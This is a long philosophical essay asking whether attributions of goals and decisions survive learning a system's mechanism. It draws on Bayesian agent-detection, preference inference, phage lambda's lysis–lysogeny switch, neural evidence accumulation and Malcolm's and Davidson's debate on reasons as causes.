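These results mostly agree with what a person would say, but they depend heavily on which models the observer considered. The triangle that switched balloons came out as an agent only because the agent models allowed for a change of goal. Without that allowance, the same path looked more like a device's. Orseau and colleagues remark that someone might say the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls", and that it seems to lose its agency once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". But avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals in their agent models,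 so the test could not have found it. The devices had no map, whereas a rule that listed a move for every square could have predicted the straight path to the balloon perfectly.

Orseau and colleagues accept much of this. They call the probability subjective and say that it depends on the observer's background knowledge.

### What happens when the observer learns the program

An invented example, which is not from their paper, shows what learning the mechanism does to the number. An observer watches a system for ten steps, with one agent model that gives each step probability 0.9 and one device model that gives each step 0.5. Then:

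- A = 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.349
- D = 0.5<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.001
- P(agent) = 0.349 ÷ 0.350 ≈ 0.997

The engineer then provides the exact program, which gives each step probability 1. If the observer replaces the old device model with this program and keeps the priors equal, D becomes 1 and P(agent) falls to 0.349 ÷ 1.349 ≈ 0.26.

A is still 0.349, so the goal predicts the behaviour exactly as well as it did before, even though the observer now has a better predictor. This counts against reading the result as support for the ignorance thesis, although it looks like support because the system is the same and only the observer's knowledge has changed.

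How far P(agent) falls also depends on the agent model's prediction errors. For the delivery robot, the agent model "it takes whichever route it believes is quicker" gives every turn probability 1, just as the code does. P(agent) would therefore drop to 0.5 when the observer learned the code and stay there, however many more trips the observer watched.

The example also gives the exact program the whole prior of the device hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues' most general version halves a model's prior for every extra bit needed to write it down. Suppose the program takes 20 bits more than the goal. Its prior is then about a million times smaller, P(agent) is still above 0.99999 after ten steps, and the program needs about 130 steps to catch up. They mention a network that plays go, whose mechanical description is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. With this prior,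 an exact description of a complicated system can remain the less probable hypothesis for a long time.

But an observer who has read the code knows which program produced the behaviour, so there seems to be no reason to penalise the program for its length. The observer would know this whether or not the system was an agent. The program might itself list the routes and calculate which one gets there first. So the fall from 0.997 to 0.26 shows that the observer has found a better predictor, but it gives no reason to think the system lacks a goal.

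Orseau and colleagues encounter this overlap themselves. If the devices include every possible program, some of them plan how to reach a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits. They consider penalizing computing time as well, but then almost everything might look like an agent, because the planning in agent models isn't penalized. They therefore suggest an extra penalty for goals. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends a good deal on how these penalties are set.

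### Comparing a goal with chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how much better a goal predicts actions than random choice does. In its example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best model of a cheese-seeking mouse predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, and a mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69. A robot that always took the quicker of two routes would also score 0.69, whether or not the observer had read its code.

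This score also depends on the observer's choice of which outcomes to measure. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system gets the maximum score if the outcome is its own actions. A system that is strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure can score close to zero. They therefore treat the score as evidence about a system's goals, and a low score as a lack of evidence. The score ignores direction, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also get 0.69.

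Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. Each answer gives a different formal goal, and they think a score shows only how well a system fits the observer's model of it. But two people who test the same mouse against the same model will get the same score, and if the mouse ignores the cheese, neither can make the score high by wanting it to be. Experiments could also answer the questions about the cheese, at least partly, by offering the mouse a different piece or making it wait.

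Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals can't be found inside a system, because the classifier may be at fault, as they mention. The delivery robot's engineer, by contrast, can find the line of code that picks the lower total. Their stronger argument is that the same goal can have very different mechanisms in different systems, so a method that finds it in one may miss it in another.

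### One system with many goals

The two *Formalising the intentional stance* papers treat agent and mechanistic descriptions of a system as compatible. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist invents a world for the system to believe in and an event that counts as success. If the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that world, the theorist may treat it as having those beliefs and that goal.

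Every system passes this test for some invented world. If the system tosses coins, the theorist can pick a world in which nothing it does affects its success, so tossing coins is as good as anything else. If it is deterministic, the theorist can pick a world in which its actual behaviour is the only best option, for example by saying that the robot believes any other turn would permanently ruin its chances. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves these results and therefore questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose.

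The invented beliefs also have to make sense over time. If an interpretation works now, an updated version will work after the system's next input, but the updated beliefs can differ from an onlooker's. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters a room where button A brings another success. If it fails, it enters an identical-looking room where button B brings success. It can't tell which has happened. Since it only needs to succeed once, it should press B, because in the other room it has nothing left to gain. It therefore acts as if it were certain that it had failed, although an onlooker would put the chance that it had succeeded at 90%. Anyone who inferred its beliefs from its behaviour without knowing its goal would get them wrong.

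On this account, learning the robot's code doesn't rule out any interpretation that fitted its complete behaviour, since the behaviour hasn't changed. McGregor and colleagues say the two descriptions are different kinds of explanation of one system, not "two competing hypotheses". That seems right, and the invented example required it. But the account also allows a stone to be interpreted as an agent. McGregor and colleagues admit that they cannot yet say which interpretations are better or more natural, and that this leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. Orseau and colleagues at least try to measure that difference with their comparison.

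### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on prior choices, which they call a *reference frame*. They start from four conditions for agency, based largely on the work of Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each one requires a choice:

- **A boundary.** When someone uses a stick, an observer can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
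- **Being the source of its actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, while a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. But whether a causal model identifies an agent depends on which variables the modeller put in.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, so an observer needs some principle for ignoring trivial goals.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

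The delivery robot shows why the boundary matters. Suppose the company moves the adding and comparing to a computer at its headquarters, which radios the robot "take B". The robot alone no longer compares anything, but the robot and the computer together do what the robot used to do. Someone who asks whether "it" decides has to say whether they mean the robot alone or the robot and the computer together.

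Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, gives the boundary an even bigger role. Samengo counts any process that brings many starting states to a few final ones as goal-directed. In one example, a demon guards a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. An observer who ignores the demon sees the gas as having the goal of gathering on the left, wherever its molecules started. An observer who includes the demon and its memory sees no loss of information about where the molecules started, and so no goal in Samengo's sense. Samengo thinks goals are absent from a complete description of every particle, and that people ascribe them where the source of order isn't evident or would take too much effort to represent. This is close to the ignorance thesis. However, Samengo's definition is so broad that a cup of coffee reaching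 room temperature would count as goal-directed. Showing that goals in this sense depend on the observer doesn't show that a dog's goals do.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. But something can be relative to a frame and still be a fact. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track, and neither speed is up to the passenger. The weak point in Abel and colleagues' argument is their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues say they have not yet defined their frames mathematically or proved their claim.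 Until someone does, it is hard to know whether all the frames are equally good or some are just bad descriptions.

Kagan and colleagues' own proposal is to look at how a system processes information inside. They distinguish three classes:

- Class I systems turn inputs into outputs without any memory.
- Class II systems have a memory but follow a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change their own rule in response to what they have done.

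They argue that a system must be in Class III to have agency, though being in Class III isn't enough. They simulated a thermostatic switch, a *memristor* (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the past voltage across it) and a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. When they fed in a regular wave and plotted output against input, the switch gave only two fixed levels of response, the memristor retraced the same loop, and the adjusting memristor's loop drifted. The delivery robot has a memory and a fixed program, so it would probably fail the test unless the company added a routine that revised the robot's method after each trip.

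If Kagan and colleagues are right, people need to know something about a thing's mechanism to tell whether it could be an agent, which is nearly the opposite of the ignorance thesis. But their classification still depends on the observer's choices. They put classic on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are also on/off, in Class II. McCarthy's thermostat shows how this can happen. Between its two switching temperatures, whether the heat is on depends on which of them the room reached last, so the thermostat needs a memory. An observer who treated the switch's position as another input could say that the thermostat has no memory. Class III has a similar problem. In Kagan and colleagues' equations, the rule for changing the rule is fixed, so an observer could count the adjustable settings as part of the memory and put the whole system in Class II.

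### Known behaviour, unknown goals

Observers who agree that a system is an agent, and who know exactly what it will do in every situation, may still not know what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a *reward function*, which says how much it values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. People don't always choose the actions they value most, so the planner can be irrational. The observer has to infer both parts from the behaviour alone.

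For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. Three of the resulting pairs are especially simple:

- The agent values nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the rewards are.
- The agent values doing exactly what it does, and its planner is perfectly rational.
- The agent values doing anything except what it does, and its planner always picks the worst option.

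Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair that fits, as scientists often do with theories, doesn't help. Any pair that fits contains enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour, and the three pairs above are barely more complex than that. A realistic account of a person is probably more complex, because it has to include many particular biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible account from one in which the person has the opposite desires and always fails to satisfy them.

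A delivery robot with the mistyped "greater than" in its code could want to be late and be good at it, or want to be early and be bad at it. Looking inside the robot helps a little. If switching it to battery-test mode changes its route, its goals seem to make a difference, which counts against the first of the three pairs. But the two remaining pairs could both describe the same comparison of the same totals.

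People still often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they share *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, and nobody can learn them from behaviour alone.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, had tried to state such assumptions. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the charges of his particles and what he would have done in other circumstances, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes and wants and what his words mean. Lewis assumed that Karl still has beliefs and desires once his physical description is complete, and that they follow from that description.

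Lewis lists six principles that an interpretation of Karl should more or less satisfy. According to the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. This rules out an interpretation on which Karl always does the opposite of what he wants, but not one on which he wants only to make exactly the movements he makes. The Principle of Charity rules out the second interpretation, because it requires us to interpret Karl as believing and wanting what we think he ought to, with allowances for his different evidence and upbringing. The other four principles mostly concern his language. For example, what he is disposed to say should normally express what he believes.

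Armstrong and Mindermann think the observer adds such principles to the data, while Lewis thinks they are part of the common-sense theory that defines beliefs and desires. Someone who knew the position of every particle in a room would still need to know what a chair is to count the chairs, but that doesn't make the number of chairs a matter of opinion. Lewis's answer is persuasive for people but less so for robots, because Charity works by comparing Karl with us, and it isn't obvious what a delivery robot ought to want.

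Lewis also did not prove that his principles leave only one interpretation. He accepted that several compromises may be equally good when no interpretation fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he wrote that anyone who showed him two different interpretations that both fitted perfectly would "have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo, and it is more an expression of confidence than an argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the opposing view, which begins with Quine, that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

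In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later decided it was a mistake to consider Karl on his own. When a mass-produced calculator is in a certain physical state, it has a particular number in its memory. Lewis says a defective calculator of the same model in that state has the same number in its memory, even if the state no longer has its usual effects. He thought beliefs and desires work the same way, so what Karl wants depends on the best interpretation of Karl's kind as a whole.

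If a crossed wire makes one robot in a fleet of a thousand take the slow route, that robot still wants to be early. If the same typing error makes all thousand take it, the best interpretation may be that they want to be late, whatever the engineer intended. A technician who traced every wire in one robot without seeing any of the others might still not know whether it wanted to be early or late.

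## Do cells, insects and neurons decide once their mechanisms are known?

Biologists often say that cells and viruses make decisions, sometimes in the same papers that explain how the decisions work. A favourite example is *phage lambda*, a virus that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Once its DNA enters a cell, the infection can have two outcomes. In *lysis*, the cell produces many new viruses and bursts. In *lysogeny*, the viral DNA joins the cell's own and lies dormant, and the cell copies it whenever it divides. Golding (2011), in *Decision Making in Living Cells*, recommends starting with lambda to learn how cells choose between fates.

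The switch depends mainly on two proteins, CI and Cro, whose genes sit on either side of a short stretch of control DNA. *Probabilistic and Flux Landscapes of the Phage λ Genetic Switch* (2012) describes how they compete for binding sites there. CI blocks the gene for Cro and the genes that would burst the cell, so the virus stays dormant. If Cro predominates, it shuts down CI and the virus bursts the cell. Each state therefore maintains itself. Under the right conditions, a dormant virus reactivates spontaneously less than once in 100 million cell generations, though damage to the cell's DNA reactivates it quickly.

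In the first few minutes, a third protein, CII, tips the switch towards dormancy by starting the production of CI, but a host enzyme keeps breaking CII down. *Counting to two* (Harju, Guessous et al., 2026) models this as a race between a protein for lysis and a protein for dormancy, in which the first to reach its threshold wins. Extra viruses speed up the production of both proteins equally, so without the enzyme the number of viruses would make little difference to which protein won. With the enzyme, the dormancy protein builds up only if it is produced faster than it is broken down. As a result, a cell usually bursts if it contains one virus but not if it contains several. This benefits the virus, because several viruses in one cell are a sign that uninfected hosts are running short.

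### Chance, cell size and votes

Two genetically identical cells in the same surroundings, each infected by one virus, can still have different fates. In 1998 Adam Arkin and colleagues simulated the switch between these fates and proposed that the random timing of chemical reactions causes the difference. Many biologists came to accept this, but Golding (2018), in *Infection by bacteriophage lambda*, points out that nobody had shown it by experiment. The simulations relied on assumptions "reflecting our ignorance" of what happens in the cell, and a model without randomness fitted the data equally well.

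St-Pierre and Endy (2008), in *Determination of cell fate selection during phage lambda infection*, found that one preexisting difference between cells, their size, helps predict the outcome of infection. Small cells tend to go dormant and large cells tend to burst. St-Pierre (2009), in a thesis of the same title, reports that roughly doubling cell size cut the rate of dormancy from 61% to 12.2%, possibly because a single set of viral genes is more dilute in a larger cell. In a pilot experiment, St-Pierre made cells glow when CII was active, and the glow matched the outcome in 62 of 63 cells. But size didn't fully determine the outcome, since there was no size above which every cell burst, and a few infected cells divided into one daughter that burst and one that survived.

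Zeng, Skinner and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making at a Subcellular Level Determines the Outcome of Bacteriophage Infection*, gave the viruses fluorescent coats so that they could count how many infected each cell. If only the concentration of viruses mattered, two viruses in a long cell would have the same effect as one virus in a cell half as long. In fact the cell with two was less likely to go dormant. Zeng and colleagues concluded that each virus "votes" and that the cell goes dormant only if the vote is unanimous. If each of *m* viruses favours dormancy with probability *p*, then:

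chance that the cell goes dormant = *p*<sup>*m*</sup>

The probability *p* itself rises with the concentration. For a cell of median length, the curve that Zeng and colleagues fitted to their data gives:

| Viruses in the cell | Chance that each favours dormancy | Chance that the cell goes dormant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 75% | 57% |
| 3 | 88% | 67% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |

Each virus responds quite sharply to the number of other viruses in the cell. But more viruses also means more individual responses that have to agree, so the cell as a whole responds much less sharply. Researchers who couldn't see the individual viruses had attributed this less sharp response to chance.

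The voting account also predicts that some votes for dormancy lose. Zeng and colleagues looked at cells that burst and found that the genetic machinery for dormancy had often started up beforehand in cells infected by several viruses, but hardly ever in cells infected by only one. It is less clear that each virus votes separately. Robb and Shahrezaei (2014), in *Stochastic Cellular Fate Decision Making by Multiple Infecting Lambda Phage*, could make the outcome depend on the number of viruses using only random gene activity and a protein threshold, and keeping the viruses apart inside the cell made little difference. However, *Emerging heterogeneous compartments by viruses in single bacterial cells* reports products of the two pathways in separate places within one cell.

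Biologists kept the word "decision" as these causes came to light, though on the ignorance thesis they should have dropped it. The word they had used in place of unknown causes was "noise", which Golding wants them to use less. They even added other terms for agency. In *Cell fate decisions emerge as phages cooperate or compete inside their host*, Trinh, Székely and colleagues (2017) followed the viruses in four colours and wrote that they cooperate during lysogeny and compete during lysis. Harju and colleagues reduce the outcome to a few equations and still call it an "informed decision".

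Someone who reserves agency concepts for phenomena not yet understood can answer that "decision" is jargon here. Physicists talk about the "flavour" of quarks without meaning taste, and a biologist who writes "cell-fate decision" may mean only that there are two outcomes and something determines which one happens. This is a fair reply, so biologists' continued use of the word doesn't by itself show that a virus decides anything.

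Huang and Bechtel (2020), in *A Phylogenetic Perspective on Distributed Decision-Making Mechanisms*, say that a mechanism decides if it evaluates alternatives using information and selects one accordingly. Picking at random isn't enough. By this standard, phage lambda became a better example of a decision when researchers discovered the causes of an outcome that everyone had put down to chance. Huang and Bechtel accept that a thermostat also meets this low standard. They deny that this trivializes the word, because they think selecting by evaluation is the central feature of deciding, and people rarely do more than this when they shift their posture or start eating. Someone who would reserve the word for fewer cases would want them to show that it is also the central feature of choosing a career.

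Even a complete account of the switch might not show whether lambda gets its decisions right. St-Pierre suggests that large cells may be worth bursting because they contain more material for new viruses. But he also suggests that the effect of size may be a by-product. If the switch uses concentration as a sign of how many viruses are present, a lone virus in a small cell will go dormant as if there were others. Dormancy in a small cell is a sensible choice under the first explanation and a mistake under the second, although the chemistry is the same. To tell them apart, biologists would have to find out why natural selection favoured the switch.

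### The wasp and the cricket

The digger wasp *Sphex* is a famous example of an insect that does not decide. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside, then comes out and pulls it in. In a story made popular by Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, whenever an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, however many times this is repeated, so her apparent foresight is a fixed routine. *Sphexishness and Capability* is about the trait named after the wasp, being stuck in a routine that is obvious to everyone else.

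*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the repetition in 1879, and follows the research up to the last study Keijzer could find, from 1985. The results don't support the story's clear message. Fabre saw one wasp repeat herself about forty times, but wasps at another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions.

Even if every wasp had repeated herself forever, the story would show less than people think. The experimenter learns that the wasp's behaviour is rigid but never looks inside her for a mechanism. Finding rigid behaviour is different from finding a mechanism, because a mechanism can be as flexible as its parts allow. The repetition isn't obviously stupid either, since a pilot who restarts her checklist after every interruption may know perfectly well what it is for.

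People who prefer the simpler account of the wasp often appeal to *Morgan's canon*. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. His fox terrier Tony could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony put his head through the railings in various places, lift the latch by accident, and then take weeks to learn to do it directly. Trial and error was therefore enough to explain the trick, though a visitor who saw only the result might have thought that Tony understood latches.

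Morgan's canon compares one psychological explanation with another. Trial and error is a lower faculty than reasoning, but a neural circuit isn't a lower faculty than either, because Morgan's dog Tony would need some circuit to do either of them. If a neural explanation always ruled out a psychological one, it would also rule out psychological explanations of human behavior. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't exclude a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has it. So the canon gives no reason to stop saying that an animal decides just because someone has found the neurons responsible.

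A feeding leech ignores touches that would normally make it swim or crawl away, as if it had weighed the meal against the danger. Huang and Bechtel describe research by Quentin Gaudry and William Kristan (2009), who found that feeding stops the leech's touch-sensitive neurons from passing on their signals. The circuits for swimming still work, but the signals don't reach them. Someone who hears a fire alarm and stays to finish dinner has made a decision, while someone who can't hear it because of earplugs hasn't. The leech seems more like the person with earplugs, except that its own feeding blocks the signals.

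Huang and Bechtel still call this a decision. It seems reasonable to say that the leech does not weigh the two signals against each other at the moment it is touched. If Gaudry and Kristan had instead found a neuron that received both signals and compared them, they would have known just as much about the leech, but the case for "weighs" would have been stronger.

### Neurons that race to a threshold

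Neuroscientists have looked for such a comparison in monkeys. In the best-known experiments, a monkey watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Some dots drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and the monkey reports the direction by moving its eyes. In *evidence-accumulation models*, the brain keeps a running total of noisy evidence, with left counting as negative and right as positive. When the total reaches an upper or lower threshold, the monkey looks in the corresponding direction.

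Suppose the evidence favours the correct side by an average of *v* per second, the thresholds are at a distance *a* from the starting point, and the noise has a standard size of 1. The simplest such model then gives:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−2*va*</sup>)

With *v* = 1 and *a* = 1, the monkey is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. Doubling the distance to the threshold raises accuracy to 98% but increases the average time to 1.93 seconds. The model accounts for both errors and decision times, and explains why faster decisions are less accurate.

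Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen (2002) recorded from neurons in the monkeys' parietal cortex whose activity behaved much like this total. It rose faster when more of the dots moved together, and reached about the same level just before the eyes moved, however long the monkeys took to respond.

The model seems to explain how the monkey decides, because it keeps most of what we ordinarily mean by deciding between two answers. It includes alternatives, reasons for each, and a point at which the monkey stops considering them. The height of the threshold corresponds to the monkey's caution. Someone could object that the model replaces the decision, since a total and a threshold leave nothing for a decider to do. But few people expected to find a decider, and William James had already denied that the brain contains one.

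McDermott would ask what justifies calling the total "evidence". Part of the answer is that researchers can change it. When William Newsome's group electrically stimulated neurons that respond to motion in one direction, monkeys reported that direction more often, as if more dots had been moving that way. There is less reason to call the climbing activity a "decision". Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) silenced the area where Roitman and Shadlen had recorded it, and the monkeys' choices hardly changed. The climbing neurons may follow a decision that other neurons make. Even a correct model of judging dots would not show whether people choose between two jobs in the same way.

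### Does the same equation make it the same thing?

In both the model of the monkey and Harju and colleagues' model of the virus, noisy quantities build up until one reaches a threshold, and the first to reach it determines the outcome. The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that this kind of overlap affects what words mean. Fruit flies, for example, take longer to choose between two strengths of a smell when the strengths are close, and a model of human decisions also fits their behavior. In her view, scientists who find such a fit have discovered that flies decide, they mean "decide" literally, and the human case no longer sets the standard for everything else. She doesn't conclude that a fly's decisions are conscious or that they matter morally as ours do.

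Her view would answer someone who reserves "decide" for the human phenomenon until it is explained, because a shared model is evidence that the human phenomenon and the fly's are of the same kind. But the same equations can describe very different processes. The accumulation model also closely fits a speck of pollen drifting down a pipe, jostled by the water until it touches one wall or the other, even though the pollen hasn't decided which wall to touch.

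Figdor can reply that a model includes what its quantities stand for, and that the pollen's position isn't evidence about anything. That seems right, but then the equation is no longer the main reason to say that the fly decides. The fly differs from the pollen because something inside it carries information about the alternatives, and the fly acts on that information. Lambda does surprisingly well on this test, because the concentration of viral genes carries information about how scarce hosts are.

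The neuroscientist M. R. Bennett (not Jonathan Bennett, who proposed the unity condition) and the philosopher P. M. S. Hacker think that many such claims don't make sense. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they accuse neuroscientists of the *mereological fallacy*, which is to ascribe to a part of an animal what only the whole animal can do. A clock keeps time, but its gears don't. Similarly, a monkey decides that the dots are moving left, but it makes no sense to say that its neurons do or don't decide this. Bennett and Hacker follow Wittgenstein, who held that we can say such things only of human beings and what behaves like them, and neurons don't behave like human beings.

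Bennett and Hacker's objection doesn't depend on how much is known about neurons. In their view, a neuron would be the wrong sort of thing to decide even if nobody knew how it worked. The objection also doesn't deny that the monkey decides, so they could accept every finding about the neurons whose firing rates climb as a discovery about what happens in a monkey when it decides.

Whether the objection is correct depends on the word, because some words apply to both a whole and its parts. A clock has weight, for example, and so does each of its gears. Dennett replied that parts of a brain can do simpler versions of what a person does, and that it is useful for scientists to describe them that way. A leech's body, for instance, contains 21 clusters of about 400 neurons each. Huang and Bechtel report that different clusters can select different movements, swimming in one and crawling in another,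 until the connections between the clusters coordinate them. A biologist needs some way to describe this, and could use "select" instead of "decide" to describe the same behavior.

Phage lambda raises the same problem, since Golding's title attributes the decision to the cell, while Zeng and colleagues attribute one decision to each virus and another to the cell. A bacterium is a whole organism, so saying that it decides doesn't commit the mereological fallacy.

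### Can a bacterium deliberate?

*E. coli* swims by spinning its flagella. When they turn one way, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward. When they turn the other way, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. Five kinds of receptor detect chemicals, and their combined signals control how often the cell tumbles. It tumbles more when food is getting scarcer or poison stronger, so on average it drifts towards better places without steering.

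Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, thinks goal-directed behaviour isn't enough to make the bacterium an agent. If natural selection has shaped a mechanism that supplies the response to every stimulus, then selection has "pre-decided" what the bacterium will do, and the bacterium causes its own behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does. Desmond locates agency in cases where an organism's inherited goals don't determine what it does, for instance because they conflict, and the individual has to settle it. He calls this deliberation and compares it to what physicists call *symmetry breaking*, as when a pencil balanced on its point falls one way although nothing favoured that direction.

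The pencil hasn't deliberated, so breaking a tie isn't enough for deliberation. Desmond adds that deliberation weighs several goals, but a critic can then raise Desmond's own objection against him. Natural selection also shaped the network that combines the signals from the five receptors, so if selection leaves nothing for the bacterium to do when it has one goal, it is hard to see why several goals would help. The philosopher Fermín Fulda takes the more modest position that bacteria are agents that pursue goals but don't think.

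The objection may be too strong. Natural selection explains why *E. coli* has this mechanism, and the mechanism explains why this bacterium tumbled just now. Similarly, the engineer who typed "less than" did not compare this morning's travel times.

Desmond's account also conflicts with Huang and Bechtel's over lambda. If biologists found a rule, shaped by natural selection, by which cell size and the number of viruses determined the outcome of every infection, there would be nothing left to decide on Desmond's account, but each infection would be a clear case of a decision on Huang and Bechtel's. Human choices favour Huang and Bechtel's view. Someone who takes the job with the better pay, the shorter commute and the nicer colleagues may have had little to deliberate about, but she has still decided to take it.

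## Does a complete mechanism leave anything for reasons to explain?

A woman takes a new job because it pays better. Suppose a neuroscientist can explain every movement of her hand as she signs the contract, in terms of neurons and muscles, without mentioning pay. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, argued that if such an explanation is complete, her reasons explain nothing, and in fact she doesn't have any.

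His own example is a man whose hat has blown onto a roof and who climbs a ladder to get it back. Malcolm imagines a finished neurophysiology, with laws that say which movement follows from each state of a nervous system. These laws and the man's neural states imply every movement he makes on the ladder, and they never refer to what he wants. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. The man's neural states are enough to produce his movements.
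2. So he would have moved in exactly the same way even if he hadn't wanted his hat.
3. If one thing causes another, then without the first the second would not have happened.
4. So his wanting the hat didn't cause him to climb, and it doesn't explain why he climbed.
5. The theory covers all human movement, so nobody's desires or intentions ever affect what they do.
6. Desires that never affected behaviour would not be desires, so people don't have any.

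Step 6 rests on a principle that Malcolm thinks is true because of what "want" means. If the man wants his hat, thinks he needs the ladder, and has no fear of heights or other obstacle, he climbs. If he stays on the ground, he didn't really want the hat. On Malcolm's view, a discovery about neurons could show that the principle never applies to anyone, but couldn't refute it.

He uses the same point to reject the compromise that both explanations are true but the neural one is more basic. Fasting makes people hungry only because it starves their cells, so the link between fasting and hunger depends on a deeper law. A truth about meaning can't depend on a law of nature in this way, but laws of nature can still affect whether anything fits the description. An accurate thermometer shows the temperature by definition, yet the expansion of mercury explains why a particular mercury thermometer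 does so.

Malcolm also thinks that nobody can consistently say that mechanism is true. Asserting something is an intentional act, so if mechanism rules out intentions, it rules out assertions too. Someone else can truthfully say that a man is unconscious, even though the man can't truthfully say it himself. But on Malcolm's argument, anyone who asserts mechanism refutes it by doing so. He admits that this argument doesn't prove mechanism false.

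The paradox is a problem only for mechanists who accept the six steps. Someone who thinks that people have both neurons and intentions can assert mechanism without paradox. In a postscript, Malcolm admitted he was not entirely convinced that complete explanations of both kinds were impossible, and he hoped his paper would provoke a good defence of the opposite view.

### Would he have climbed anyway?

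Alvin Goldman replied in 1969 that step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. The voltages in the delivery robot's circuits, for example, are enough to send it along route B, but that doesn't mean it would have taken B whatever the totals were. If B's total had been 14 minutes, the voltages would have been different too. Goldman supposed that laws might connect desires to neural states in a similar way. If so, a man who didn't want his hat would have been in a different neural state and would have stayed on the ground.

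Malcolm supported step 2 with a story in which a man turns a doorknob and the door opens, but a hidden motor opened it. The motor would have opened the door whatever the man did. The story doesn't help Malcolm much, because there is no reason to think that a person's neurons would have fired in the same way whatever the person wanted.

Goldman's reply does not rule out that a neural state causes both the desire and the climbing, while the desire itself does nothing. A drop in air pressure similarly causes both a barometer's fall and a storm. Malcolm thought this view absurd, because it would allow the neural state that makes people climb ladders to always produce an intention not to climb them.

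In 1963 Donald Davidson argued that reasons are causes. Suppose a man climbs a ladder to get his hat, and he also wants to look into his neighbour's garden. He has two reasons to climb, but he may have climbed only for the hat. According to Davidson, this is true if his desire for the hat caused him to climb and the other desire didn't. Few of his opponents had a good alternative account of the difference.

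Their main objection was that wanting and doing are linked in meaning. Sayre-McCord (1989) points out in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes* that this link shows reasons aren't causes only if we also accept David Hume's principle that causes and effects are conceptually separate. Davidson held that links in meaning connect descriptions, not events. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic, but a faulty heater may still have caused the fire.

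Davidson later added that every mental event is also a physical event. If he is right, the man's desire is already in the neuroscientist's account, under another description. Malcolm had dismissed such identities as meaningless, because nobody could discover where in the brain an intention is. But physicists identified the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules without first finding where in the gas the temperature was.

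Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, asked why a mechanistic explanation ever seems to displace a man's reasons, and avoided the question of identity. He imagines a man who can't or won't say the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a neighbour suspects a bet. Then a surgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, and both drop their theories. Malcolm's principle that finding the mechanism refutes the reason seems to follow.

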